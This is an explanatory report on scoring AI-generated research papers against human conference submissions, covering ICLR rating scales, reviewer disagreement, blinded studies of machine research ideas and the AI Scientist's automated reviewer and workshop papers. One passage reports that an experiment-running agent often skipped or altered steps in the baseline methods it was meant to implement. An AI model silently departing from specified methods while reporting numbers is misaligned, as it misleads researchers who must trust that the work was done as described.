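# Scoring AI-generated research papers against human conference submissions: blinded rating scales and the comparison of score distributions

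## How peer review turns a paper into a number

Some AI systems now carry out entire research projects, from choosing a question to writing and running the code and writing up the results as a paper. To show how good the papers are, the people who build these systems often have a person or program score each one as a machine-learning conference reviewer would, then compare the average score with the average for papers that people submitted. In this report, a machine paper is one whose research and text an AI system produced, and a human paper is one that human authors submitted to a venue, perhaps with some AI help.

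If a system's papers average 5 out of 10 and the human submissions average 4, the system may write better papers than people do. Whether the scores show this depends on what a 5 means on the review form, which human papers were scored, who scored each set, and how much two readers of the same paper would disagree.

### From submission to decision

Most of the comparisons use the review form of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. ICLR is convenient because it keeps a public page for every paper it reviews, including rejected ones, while the public records of NeurIPS and ICML, two other large conferences, consist mostly of accepted papers (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*).

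Authors submit their paper without their names on it. The organisers reject papers that break the rules (a "desk rejection") and send each of the others to three or four anonymous reviewers, who are also researchers. Each reviewer writes comments and gives the paper several scores. The most important is the overall rating, whose labels run from strong reject to strong accept. Reviewers also score soundness, presentation and contribution, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

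Each reviewer decides how much the sub-scores count toward the overall rating, which the form does not calculate from them. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, estimated the weights by comparing reviewers of the same paper. At ICLR 2025, one extra point for contribution was associated with an overall rating about 0.49 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.32 for soundness and 0.20 for presentation. These are only associations, since a reviewer who likes a paper may simply score everything higher.

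After the first reviews comes the rebuttal, when authors reply and revise their papers and reviewers may change their ratings. ICLR's reviewer guide for the 2026 conference set aside about three weeks for this stage. Reviewers who change a rating nearly always raise it. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that among 2025 papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. First-round and final scores are therefore different measurements, and anyone comparing averages needs to know which they have.

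An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and the discussion and decides whether to accept each paper. One label on the review form marks a paper as just good enough to accept, but the area chair does not have to follow the scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examined ICLR decisions from 2019 to 2025 in a band of scores around the point where a paper had an even chance of acceptance. That chance rose from roughly 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top.

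Conferences host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme and generally set a lower standard for papers. ICLR tells its main-track reviewers to judge whether a submission adds new knowledge of sufficient value to the community. Under the *Reviewer Guidelines* (2026) for a workshop on where large language models need to improve, reviewers judge whether the paper is easy to understand and makes a reasonable argument that fits the theme. A 6 from a workshop reviewer may therefore not mean the same thing as a 6 from a main-track reviewer.

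### The ICLR scale, and how it changed

ICLR's overall rating has six levels, and the conference changed the numbers for three of them between 2025 and 2026. Sharma and colleagues reproduce the form used in 2024 and 2025. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) gives the 2026 levels in shorter words, such as "weak accept" for a 6, but in the same order.

| Reviewer's verdict | ICLR 2024 and 2025 | ICLR 2026 |
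|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 1 | 0 |
| Reject, not good enough | 3 | 2 |
| Just below the acceptance threshold | 5 | 4 |
| Just above the acceptance threshold | 6 | 6 |
| Accept, a good paper | 8 | 8 |
| Strong accept, worth highlighting | 10 | 10 |

The 2026 review form lowered every reject score by one point and left the accept scores unchanged. On the 2025 form, a 5 meant that a paper fell just short of acceptance. Reviewers can't give a 5 on the 2026 form, and an average of 5 is halfway between the two borderline scores, 4 and 6. A reviewer who switched from one borderline verdict to the other changed the score by one point in 2025 and by two in 2026.

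ICLR switched again for 2027, to a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 4 could now be the top mark or a narrow rejection, depending on the year.

### What human submissions score

Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* compiles scores from OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review. It represents each paper by the average of its reviewers' ratings, so the standard deviation measures the spread of these averages across papers.

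| Group | 2025: papers | 2025: mean (SD) | 2026: papers | 2026: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 11,672 | 5.12 (1.25) | 19,814 | 4.21 (1.15) |
| Accepted | 3,703 | 6.43 (0.68) | 5,340 | 5.39 (0.79) |
| Rejected | 4,911 | 4.77 (0.92) | 8,418 | 3.96 (0.89) |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 2,993 | 4.05 (0.81) | 5,134 | 3.36 (0.80) |

The groups overlap a good deal. In 2025 ICLR accepted a paper that averaged 3.7 and rejected one that averaged 7.5.

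The mean for all submissions fell by 0.91 points in a year. Most of that fall, and quite possibly all of it, comes from how and when the conference recorded the scores, so I would not read it as a collapse in quality.

The two figures come from different stages of review. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and leaked the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttal. The 2026 scores are therefore initial ratings, while the 2025 scores are final ratings, recorded after weeks in which nearly every change was an increase. Arbuzov and colleagues report a first-round mean of 4.78 for 2025, and using that mean alone narrows the gap by about a third of a point.

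The new numbers can account for the rest. In the first round of 2025, 32.6% of ratings were a 1 or a 3, and 35.6% were a 5. If the same reviewers had given the same verdicts on the 2026 form, each of those ratings would have been one point lower, and the mean would have dropped by 0.68, to 4.10. The mean ICLR recorded in 2026 was a little higher than that. The calculation assumes that reviewers choose by the words and not by the digits. Some surely look at the digits, and a reviewer who hesitates between a 5 and a 6 may behave differently when the choice is between a 4 and a 6. Still, if a system's papers were scored on the 2025 form and compared with human papers from 2026, the system could start with a lead of roughly 0.7 points solely because of the change in numbering.

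Acceptance rates also depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR reports 5,355 acceptances out of 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, or 27.4%. The rate rises to 38.9% if only the 13,763 papers that were neither withdrawn nor desk-rejected are counted. The corresponding rates for 2025 are 31.7% and 43.0%. Authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews, so excluding withdrawn papers removes many of the weakest ones.

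Scores also cluster around the acceptance threshold. In the first round of 2025, about 60% of ratings were a 5 or a 6, and only 8% were an 8 or a 10. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates the effect on ICLR 2026 decisions with a simple model in which the conference accepts the papers with the highest mean ratings. In this model, if one randomly chosen reviewer of a paper changed their rating by one level, the decision would flip for about 30% of submissions.

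### How far reviewers disagree

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently two groups of reviewers judge the same papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees separately review about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 accepted by both. The correlation between the committees' mean scores was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

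They also asked where the disagreement came from, and split each score into three parts:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the part of a paper's quality on which its reviewers agree, *b* is how generous or harsh a reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of *f*, *b* and *ε* were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. General harshness therefore accounts for little of the variation, and a conference can correct for it. After that correction, about half of the remaining variation is opinion that the other reviewers do not share.

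The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, analysed 882 papers for which the conference had recruited twice the usual number of reviewers and split them at random into two committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). If they had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

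The correlation between the two committees' mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion barely improved agreement. A correlation of 0.58 means that one committee's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. The scores are therefore informative but far from precise.

Only part of this disagreement is error. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Some authors also put more effort into answering the friendlier set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still disagreed.

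Arbuzov and colleagues found that first-round ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a variance of 2.05, so two reviewers would typically differ by about 1.6 points, more than the one-point lead in the opening example. After allowing for reviewer noise, the variance between papers was 0.49, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The mean of four reviewers' ratings has a random error of about 0.7 points, as large as the real spread between papers.

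Averaging over more papers reduces this kind of random error, so the average score is quite precise for thousands of submissions but imprecise for three or four AI-generated papers.

Even a stable score may not measure a paper's worth. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of the 2014 papers seven years later and found that review scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth, but the result suggests that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. A rise in the average score of AI-generated papers from 3 to 5 may therefore be more informative than a rise from 6 to 8.

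### What an average leaves out

Take eight invented papers, each with two reviewers, on the 2026 scale:

| Group | Ratings of each paper | Mean rating of each paper | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine papers | 4 and 6, 4 and 6, 4 and 6, 4 and 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Human papers | 2 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 8 and 8 | 2, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |

A paper's mean rating is the average of its reviewers' ratings, and a group's mean is the average of its papers' mean ratings. A group's distribution is the full set of those paper means, such as 5, 5, 5, 5 for one group and 2, 2, 4, 8 for another.

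The machine papers have the higher mean score, and a machine paper picked at random beats a human paper picked at random three times in four. But a conference that accepted papers averaging 6 or more would take one human paper and no machine papers. Which group did better depends on whether the point of research is to produce the occasional very good paper, which favors the human group, or to avoid bad ones, which favors the machine group. Comparing the group means can't settle that. A paper's own mean can also hide disagreement between reviewers, since a 2 and an 8 average 5, just as two 5s do, and an editor would want to know why the reviewers disagreed.

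The result also depends heavily on which human papers the machine papers are compared with. In the ICLR 2026 figures, a machine average of 5 would be above the average for all submissions (4.21) and for rejected papers (3.96), but below the average for accepted papers (5.39). In the final ratings from 2025, the same 5 would be slightly below the average for all submissions.

Many evaluations use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads a paper and returns scores, either alone or as part of a larger pipeline. An LLM judge might rank papers in much the same order as human reviewers do but rate every one a point higher. Its calibration is how closely its scores match those of human reviewers for the same papers, in level and spread as well as order. Unless that match has been checked, an average score from an LLM judge and one from conference reviewers can't be assumed to be on the same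 scale, even if both are out of 10.

Scores from human reviewers also partly reflect the use of LLMs. Sharma and colleagues estimated from word frequencies that about 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews contained a substantial amount of LLM-written text, compared with about 3% of the papers. Across 2024 and 2025, scores for human papers were about a quarter of a point higher on average in reviews with such text than in other reviews.

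In a blinded rating, the human rater does not know whether a machine or a person produced the paper. Ordinary conference anonymity hides only which people wrote the paper, and reviewers assume that people did. A rater who knows that a paper came from a machine may forgive its faults or look for them, and either could change the score by as much as the one-point gap under dispute.

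## Si, Yang and Hashimoto: blinded experts score human and machine ideas, then the finished projects

Three Stanford researchers ran the most carefully blinded comparison of human and machine research by human raters, in two stages. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts gave blinded ratings to written proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), other researchers carried out some of those proposals, and a new set of experts scored the results.

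The experts rated proposals of about a thousand words and, later, short project reports, none of which were conference submissions. The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, so the results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but the design is still worth studying.

### Making the proposals look alike

Si and colleagues recruited 49 people, mostly PhD students, to write one idea each. Each writer had to have published a paper at a major AI venue. Writers had ten days and received $300, with another $1,000 for the five best-rated ideas. They spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. On average, they ranked their submission around the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The human ideas are therefore ordinary work by capable junior researchers.

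The machine's ideas went through much heavier selection than the human ones. For each topic, a program retrieved related papers, had Claude write 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200. Claude then compared these in pairs, and the top-ranked few on each topic entered the study. This favours the machine, although being able to produce 200 candidates with little effort is one of its advantages. Si also picked 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, including some already in the first set, to estimate how well the machine's ideas could score with a better judge choosing them.

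Si and colleagues limited ideas to seven topics, because reviewers might otherwise have scored the taste in topics of people and programs. All seven were about prompting, which means getting better behaviour from a language model through the wording of its instructions. They included reducing bias, writing code and solving mathematical problems. Each human writer chose a topic and the program supplied an idea on the same one, so each topic had equal numbers of human and machine ideas. Both sides could still choose any problem within a topic. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) matches them more closely by giving both the same set of earlier papers to build on.

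The human writers and the program used the same template, with a title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. An LLM then rewrote every proposal in the same style. It was told to change only wording and formatting, except that it updated any mention of Claude or LLaMA to the latest version so that an old model name would not make an idea look dated. Si checked each human proposal afterwards to make sure nothing had been lost.

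In a small test, expert judges tried to tell the rewritten human and machine ideas apart and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The machine proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words to the human proposals' 902, and a longer plan can look more thorough.

### The form and the reviewers

Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality. The table shows the main labels, paraphrased, for three of these scales.

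| Score | Novelty | Feasibility for a PhD student in one to two months | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many identical ideas exist | Impossible | Critically flawed or trivial |
| 3 | Very similar ideas are easy to find | Very challenging | Clear rejection |
| 5 | Some differences, too few for a paper | Possible with changes to the plan | Just below acceptance |
| 6 | Probably different enough for a paper | Feasible with reasonable planning | Just above acceptance |
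| 8 | Major differences from existing ideas | Straightforward | Clear accept |
| 10 | Very different, and clever | A few days' work | Among the top 5% of published ideas |

As on ICLR's 2025 form, a 5 is below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is above it. But these averages can't be compared with ICLR's, because reviewers here could also give a 4 or a 7, which ICLR's form didn't offer, and they were judging an idea without results.

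Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews. Each chose two preferred topics and received two to seven randomly assigned proposals on those topics, including at least one human and one machine idea. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution, and every proposal had two to four reviewers. An honour code forbade reviewers from using AI tools.

### More novel, and perhaps less feasible

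| Mean score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by Claude | Machine ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, the machine ideas scored about halfway between "not quite enough for a paper" and "probably enough". Si and colleagues compared the machine and human scores in several ways to check that the result didn't depend on the method. The first test used all the data by treating every review as a separate data point, but reviews of the same idea are not independent. The second removed that problem by averaging each idea's reviews. Neither corrects for a generous reviewer who happened to receive more machine ideas, so a third test subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas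 from their average for machine ideas. Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between reviewers, ideas and topics at once.

The next table compares the Claude-ranked ideas with the human ones. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

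| Unit of analysis | Novelty difference | p | Feasibility difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review (109 machine, 119 human) | +0.80 | below 0.01 | −0.27 | 1.00 |
| Idea (49 and 49) | +0.76 | 0.03 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| Reviewer (70) | +0.94 | below 0.01 | −0.29 | 0.36 |
| Mixed-effects model | +0.76 | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.31 |

The difference in novelty is significant in every test. The difference in feasibility is significant in none, so the paper's summary that machine ideas were slightly weaker on feasibility describes a tendency that could easily be chance. On the overall score, the machine ideas Claude selected had no significant advantage in any of the first three tests. Those Si selected had a significant advantage when the unit of analysis was the review or the reviewer, but narrowly missed significance when it was the idea (p = 0.06). The paper discloses that Si had expected the machine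 to win, while the other two authors had expected no difference.

The reviewers agreed poorly. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and tested whether one half could identify the ideas that the other half placed in the top or bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on language models. Differences in reviewers' general harshness also mattered more than they did at NeurIPS in 2014. In the novelty model, the variance due to harshness was about twice the variance between ideas.

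The reviewers may also have missed plagiarism. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts were told to presume plagiarism and look for it in 50 machine-written research documents, including four of the proposals that Si and colleagues had made public. They judged several previously showcased examples to be plagiarised. Ordinary reviewers don't read this way, so a novelty score may partly reflect how hard the reader searched for earlier work.

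### Carrying the ideas out

For the second stage, Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Those 43 carried out 19 human ideas and 24 machine ideas. Each researcher named their preferred topics and then received a random idea from those topics, without learning its source. They had three months, and spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results in a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as datasets or comparison methods, but not the proposed method.

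Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blinded reviews of the papers and code, 85 for human ideas and 96 for machine ideas. The next table shows the same 43 ideas as proposals and as finished projects.

| Measure | Human ideas: before, after | Change | Machine ideas: before, after | Change | p for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
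| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

Machine ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The firm result is that scores fell more for machine ideas than for human ones. With one average score per project, none of the final differences is significant. Human ideas are significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score only if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, which they are not. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that they could not confirm it.

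Neither group scored well in absolute terms. Reviewers were asked to judge the reports as short papers, and an overall score of 4 still meant rejection.

### What random assignment adds

The study randomly assigned human and machine ideas to people with similar training, who carried out the projects and wrote the reports. Differences in skill or effort should therefore roughly even out, so a systematic difference in the results can be traced to the ideas. When human and machine papers are taken from the archives instead, a difference in scores could also come from who ran the experiments, how long they worked, how well they write, or which failures they left out. Having people write all the reports also strengthens the blinding, since there were no machine-written project reports for reviewers to recognise.

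The reviewers' checks fit this account. Projects based on human ideas averaged 6.48 out of 10 for how faithfully they followed the original plan, and those based on machine ideas averaged 6.42. Both groups scored 3.58 out of 5 for code quality.

Comparing each idea with its own earlier score helps further. Write *M* for the mean score of the machine ideas and *H* for that of the human ideas. The difference in change is then

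*D* = (*M*<sub>after</sub> − *M*<sub>before</sub>) − (*H*<sub>after</sub> − *H*<sub>before</sub>)

For effectiveness, *D* = (4.125 − 6.003) − (4.782 − 4.833) = −1.83. If project reviewers are harsher than proposal reviewers, or the new form is stricter, both groups' scores fall by the same amount and *D* stays the same. This is useful because reviewers predicted effectiveness on the first form and judged it from experimental results on the second.

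Randomisation doesn't remove every problem in a sample this small. A third of the recruits dropped out, though only one did so because the idea was too vague to carry out. Those who finished spent about 19 hours less on machine ideas than on human ones. The machine ideas that people carried out also had unusually good initial scores for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 against about 5.5 in the full machine sets, while the human ideas started slightly below their usual level (4.83 against 5.10). Scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall when measured again. Starting from the full-set averages instead would shrink *D* for effectiveness from −1.83 to about −1.1. This rough correction suggests that luck explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

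Because people did all the work after the idea, the results don't measure how well a machine runs experiments or writes a paper.

### Why the scores fell

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and many gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that a machine idea would be worth publishing if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers looked at whether the method beat existing ones. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which reviewers had rarely mentioned at the proposal stage.

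Some machine plans included work that the researchers did not or could not carry out. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an LLM to rate the answers instead, and a project reviewer then complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six machine ideas and no human ideas, though excluding those six barely changes the results. Another machine plan relied on a dataset that did not exist.

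The proposal scores also barely predicted which projects would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score as a proposal and as a finished project was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a strong one.

So a score given to an untested proposal partly measures how convincing its predicted results sound, which in this case favoured the machine. A finished paper gives reviewers more evidence than a proposal, provided that its results are real. When Si and colleagues built an agent to run the experiments automatically in 2024, its code ran, but it often skipped or altered steps in the methods it was supposed to compare. A reviewer who saw only the resulting numbers would have had to trust that the methods had been implemented as described.

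### Tests with newer models

Later studies repeat parts of the first stage, with mixed results. *AInstein* (2025) reports a small blind comparison (N = 20) in which experts preferred LLM solutions to published ones for problems taken from ICLR 2026 papers. This result is consistent with the original novelty finding.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the original design. For each of eight projects, a researcher and three mid-2025 models each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. Because the experts had supplied the goals, the comparison tests planning more than originality. Two newer LLM judges scored the machine plans about a point higher than the human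 ones.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear human lead. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers that researchers released in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success, a weakness that had emerged in the 2025 study only after people carried out the ideas. This comparison was harder for the models than the 2024 one, because the human ideas had already become papers, whereas the writers in 2024 mostly submitted ideas they had just thought of. The six models were also mostly small or cheap.

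Blinding has also become harder. Liu and colleagues' reviewers correctly identified 79% of machine plans and 72% of human plans, even though ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. In Zhong and colleagues' study, reviewers labelled the work as AI-generated in 86% of reviews of machine proposals and 39% of reviews of human papers.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 proposals from student teams working with or without AI and found no significant difference in human ratings. But only one of the 20 research questions had proposals from both kinds of team, so differences between the questions could have hidden an effect of AI or looked like one.

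None of these four studies had people carry out the ideas. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes a 2026 follow-up in which Si and other colleagues had programs carry out ideas about training language models. Using the experimental results to guide the search for ideas produced methods that beat the baselines, but training a model to get better results could make its ideas less varied.

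## The AI Scientist: three machine papers in a workshop's blind review

The AI Scientist runs experiments and writes papers itself, work that people did in the second stage of Si and colleagues' study. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that an LLM judge scored hundreds of its papers and human reviewers at an ICLR workshop scored three.

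Given a broad topic, the system uses language models to propose ideas and searches an index of published papers to rule out ideas that already exist. It then writes and runs the code, fixes crashes, draws the figures and writes the paper, including the references. In its older mode, it modifies a working program that people supply. The newer mode, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) introduced, produced the workshop papers. In this mode, the system writes code from scratch and tries many variants of each experiment in a branching search, repairing those that fail and refining the most promising. A paper takes several hours to 15 hours.

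### The Automated Reviewer

The team's LLM judge, the Automated Reviewer, fills in a NeurIPS review form with sub-scores, an overall rating from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject. On this form a 4 is a borderline reject and a 5 is a borderline accept, so a 5 is above the acceptance threshold here but below it on ICLR's 2025 form. The judge uses OpenAI's o4-mini, which writes five separate reviews of each paper and then, acting as area chair, merges them into a final meta-review.

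Lu and colleagues compared the program's decisions with ICLR's real ones on two sets of papers. The first set was 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions may have been in o4-mini's training data. The second set came from 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data ends. For a human benchmark, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and scored one committee's decisions against the other's, which they treated as correct.

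| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Rejecting everything, ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

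The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted. The false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match, which is a poor guide on its own, since rejecting everything already gets 0.56 on the 2025 papers. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the reviewer's success rate on accepted papers and its success rate on rejected ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn accepted paper scores above a randomly drawn rejected one, with 0.5 for guessing. F1 combines precision (how many of the reviewer's acceptances are right) with recall (how many of the accepted papers it finds):

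F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66 after the cutoff, a drop within the margins of error. The model may still have memorized some of the older decisions.

### Is it as good as a human reviewer?

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on par with people. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it accepts bad papers more often than people do and rejects good ones less often. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer preprint of the same paper, that the human committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers it should have accepted (48%) and rejected 462 of the 558 it should have rejected (83%). The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the good 2025 papers and rejected 48% of the bad ones.

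Suppose a system writes 100 papers that all deserve rejection. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 52 of them and the human committee about 17. If 32% of the papers deserved acceptance, as at ICLR 2025, the Automated Reviewer would accept 62% of all the papers, and most of its acceptances would be mistakes. When judging whether a machine's papers are any good, accepting weak papers is the more serious error, and balanced accuracy doesn't show how often it happens.

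The program's apparent win over people is on F1, where it scored 0.67 to the committee's 0.49. But F1 goes up when a larger share of the papers are good, and 44% of the 2025 test papers were acceptances, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. With the 2025 mix, the human committee's error rates would give an F1 of 0.57. A program that accepted every paper would score higher, at 0.61, so F1 is not much use here. Yamada and colleagues note that the difference between the two pools of papers could explain the program's higher F1.

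The researchers also disclose that the accepted ICLR papers in the test were final versions, while the rejected ones were original submissions. The accepted papers could already have been revised on reviewers' advice, so the program may have scored well partly because they were more polished.

The wording of the instructions strongly affects how many papers the program accepts. In side tests with a single o4-mini review, Yamada and colleagues found that the model let through 88% of the rejected papers when told to accept if unsure, 45% with neutral wording, and 18% when told to reject if unsure. The 18% is almost exactly the human rate, and with that wording the model still missed fewer good papers than the human committee did (41% against 52%). AUC was 0.70 with both the neutral and the strict wording, so strictness changed the acceptance threshold without changing how well the model ranked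 papers. The team kept the neutral wording. The choice of model mattered as much, with GPT-4o letting through 3% of the rejected papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%.

All these tests used human papers. Only the three machine papers submitted to the workshop have scores from both the program and human reviewers. The program did not score them leniently, and with its usual instructions it put all three below the conference bar. After the team adjusted the instructions to a workshop's standard, it put only the paper that the human reviewers liked above the bar. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three papers, and the program's threshold is adjustable.

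### Newer models, higher scores

Lu and colleagues then had the Automated Reviewer score papers that the system wrote with different language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models produced higher-scoring papers. A linear fit on the models' release dates accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517, p < 0.00001), and the team expects scores to keep rising.

The evidence is weaker than that p-value makes it look. Each model worked on only three ideas, and its average covers six papers in the newer mode or three in the older one. With about a dozen model averages, the same fit would give a p-value just under 0.01. The published figure presumably counts each paper separately, although papers by the same model on the same idea are hardly independent. The companion result, that papers improve when the system is allowed to run more experiments, has a similar problem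 because the 30 scores at each budget come from only six papers, each reviewed five times.

Some upward trend is still likely, since newer models write better code and make fewer careless errors, but three ideas per model are too few to measure its slope. No humans rated these papers, so part of the rise could come from newer models writing in ways that another language model scores higher.

The scores were low. In the older mode, papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 2.9 and 3.4 on three topics, and the best got a 5. Lu and colleagues describe the more recent papers as approaching the borderline for a workshop, assuming that a conference score of 4 is roughly equivalent to a borderline workshop paper. The program's decisions don't always match its scores. It gave one paper on how networks learn arithmetic an overall 5, a borderline accept, but rejected it.

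### Three papers among 43

For the human test, the team chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on things that went wrong in deep learning. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the test. The workshop reviewed 43 papers, three of them by the AI Scientist. Reviewers knew that a few submissions were machine-written but not which, and they could opt out of reviewing any that might be.

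The team chose the three papers from a much larger set of ideas and drafts. The system generated 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 in applications. For the three ideas the team picked, it made 30 attempts at the experiments and produced 37 write-ups, 24 of them for the paper that succeeded. People checked whether each idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea called for, and whether the manuscript had broken references or missing figures. For the applied paper, they also downloaded the dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size. They did not edit the papers. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the submissions as the three the team thought were best, taking variety into account.

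Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist*, the experiment's public code page, lists all nine workshop ratings. Yamada and colleagues print most of the reviews, along with the team's ratings of its own system's papers.

| Paper | Workshop ratings | Mean | Team's rating as a workshop paper | Team's rating as a conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
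| Detecting crop pests in photographs | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |

On the workshop's form, a 3 meant a clear rejection, a 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold, and a 7 meant a good paper. The team used a different form, on which a 5 is a borderline accept. The team concluded that the first paper met the standard for a workshop and that none of the three met the standard for ICLR's main conference.

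The first paper scored 6.33, which ranked in the top 45% of submissions, or around 19th of 43, at a workshop that accepted 70%. Sakana AI later wrote that it had scored higher than 55% of the human papers. But 6.33 was the best of the three machine papers' scores. Their average was 4.67, below the acceptance threshold, and most other evaluations of machine papers report an average.

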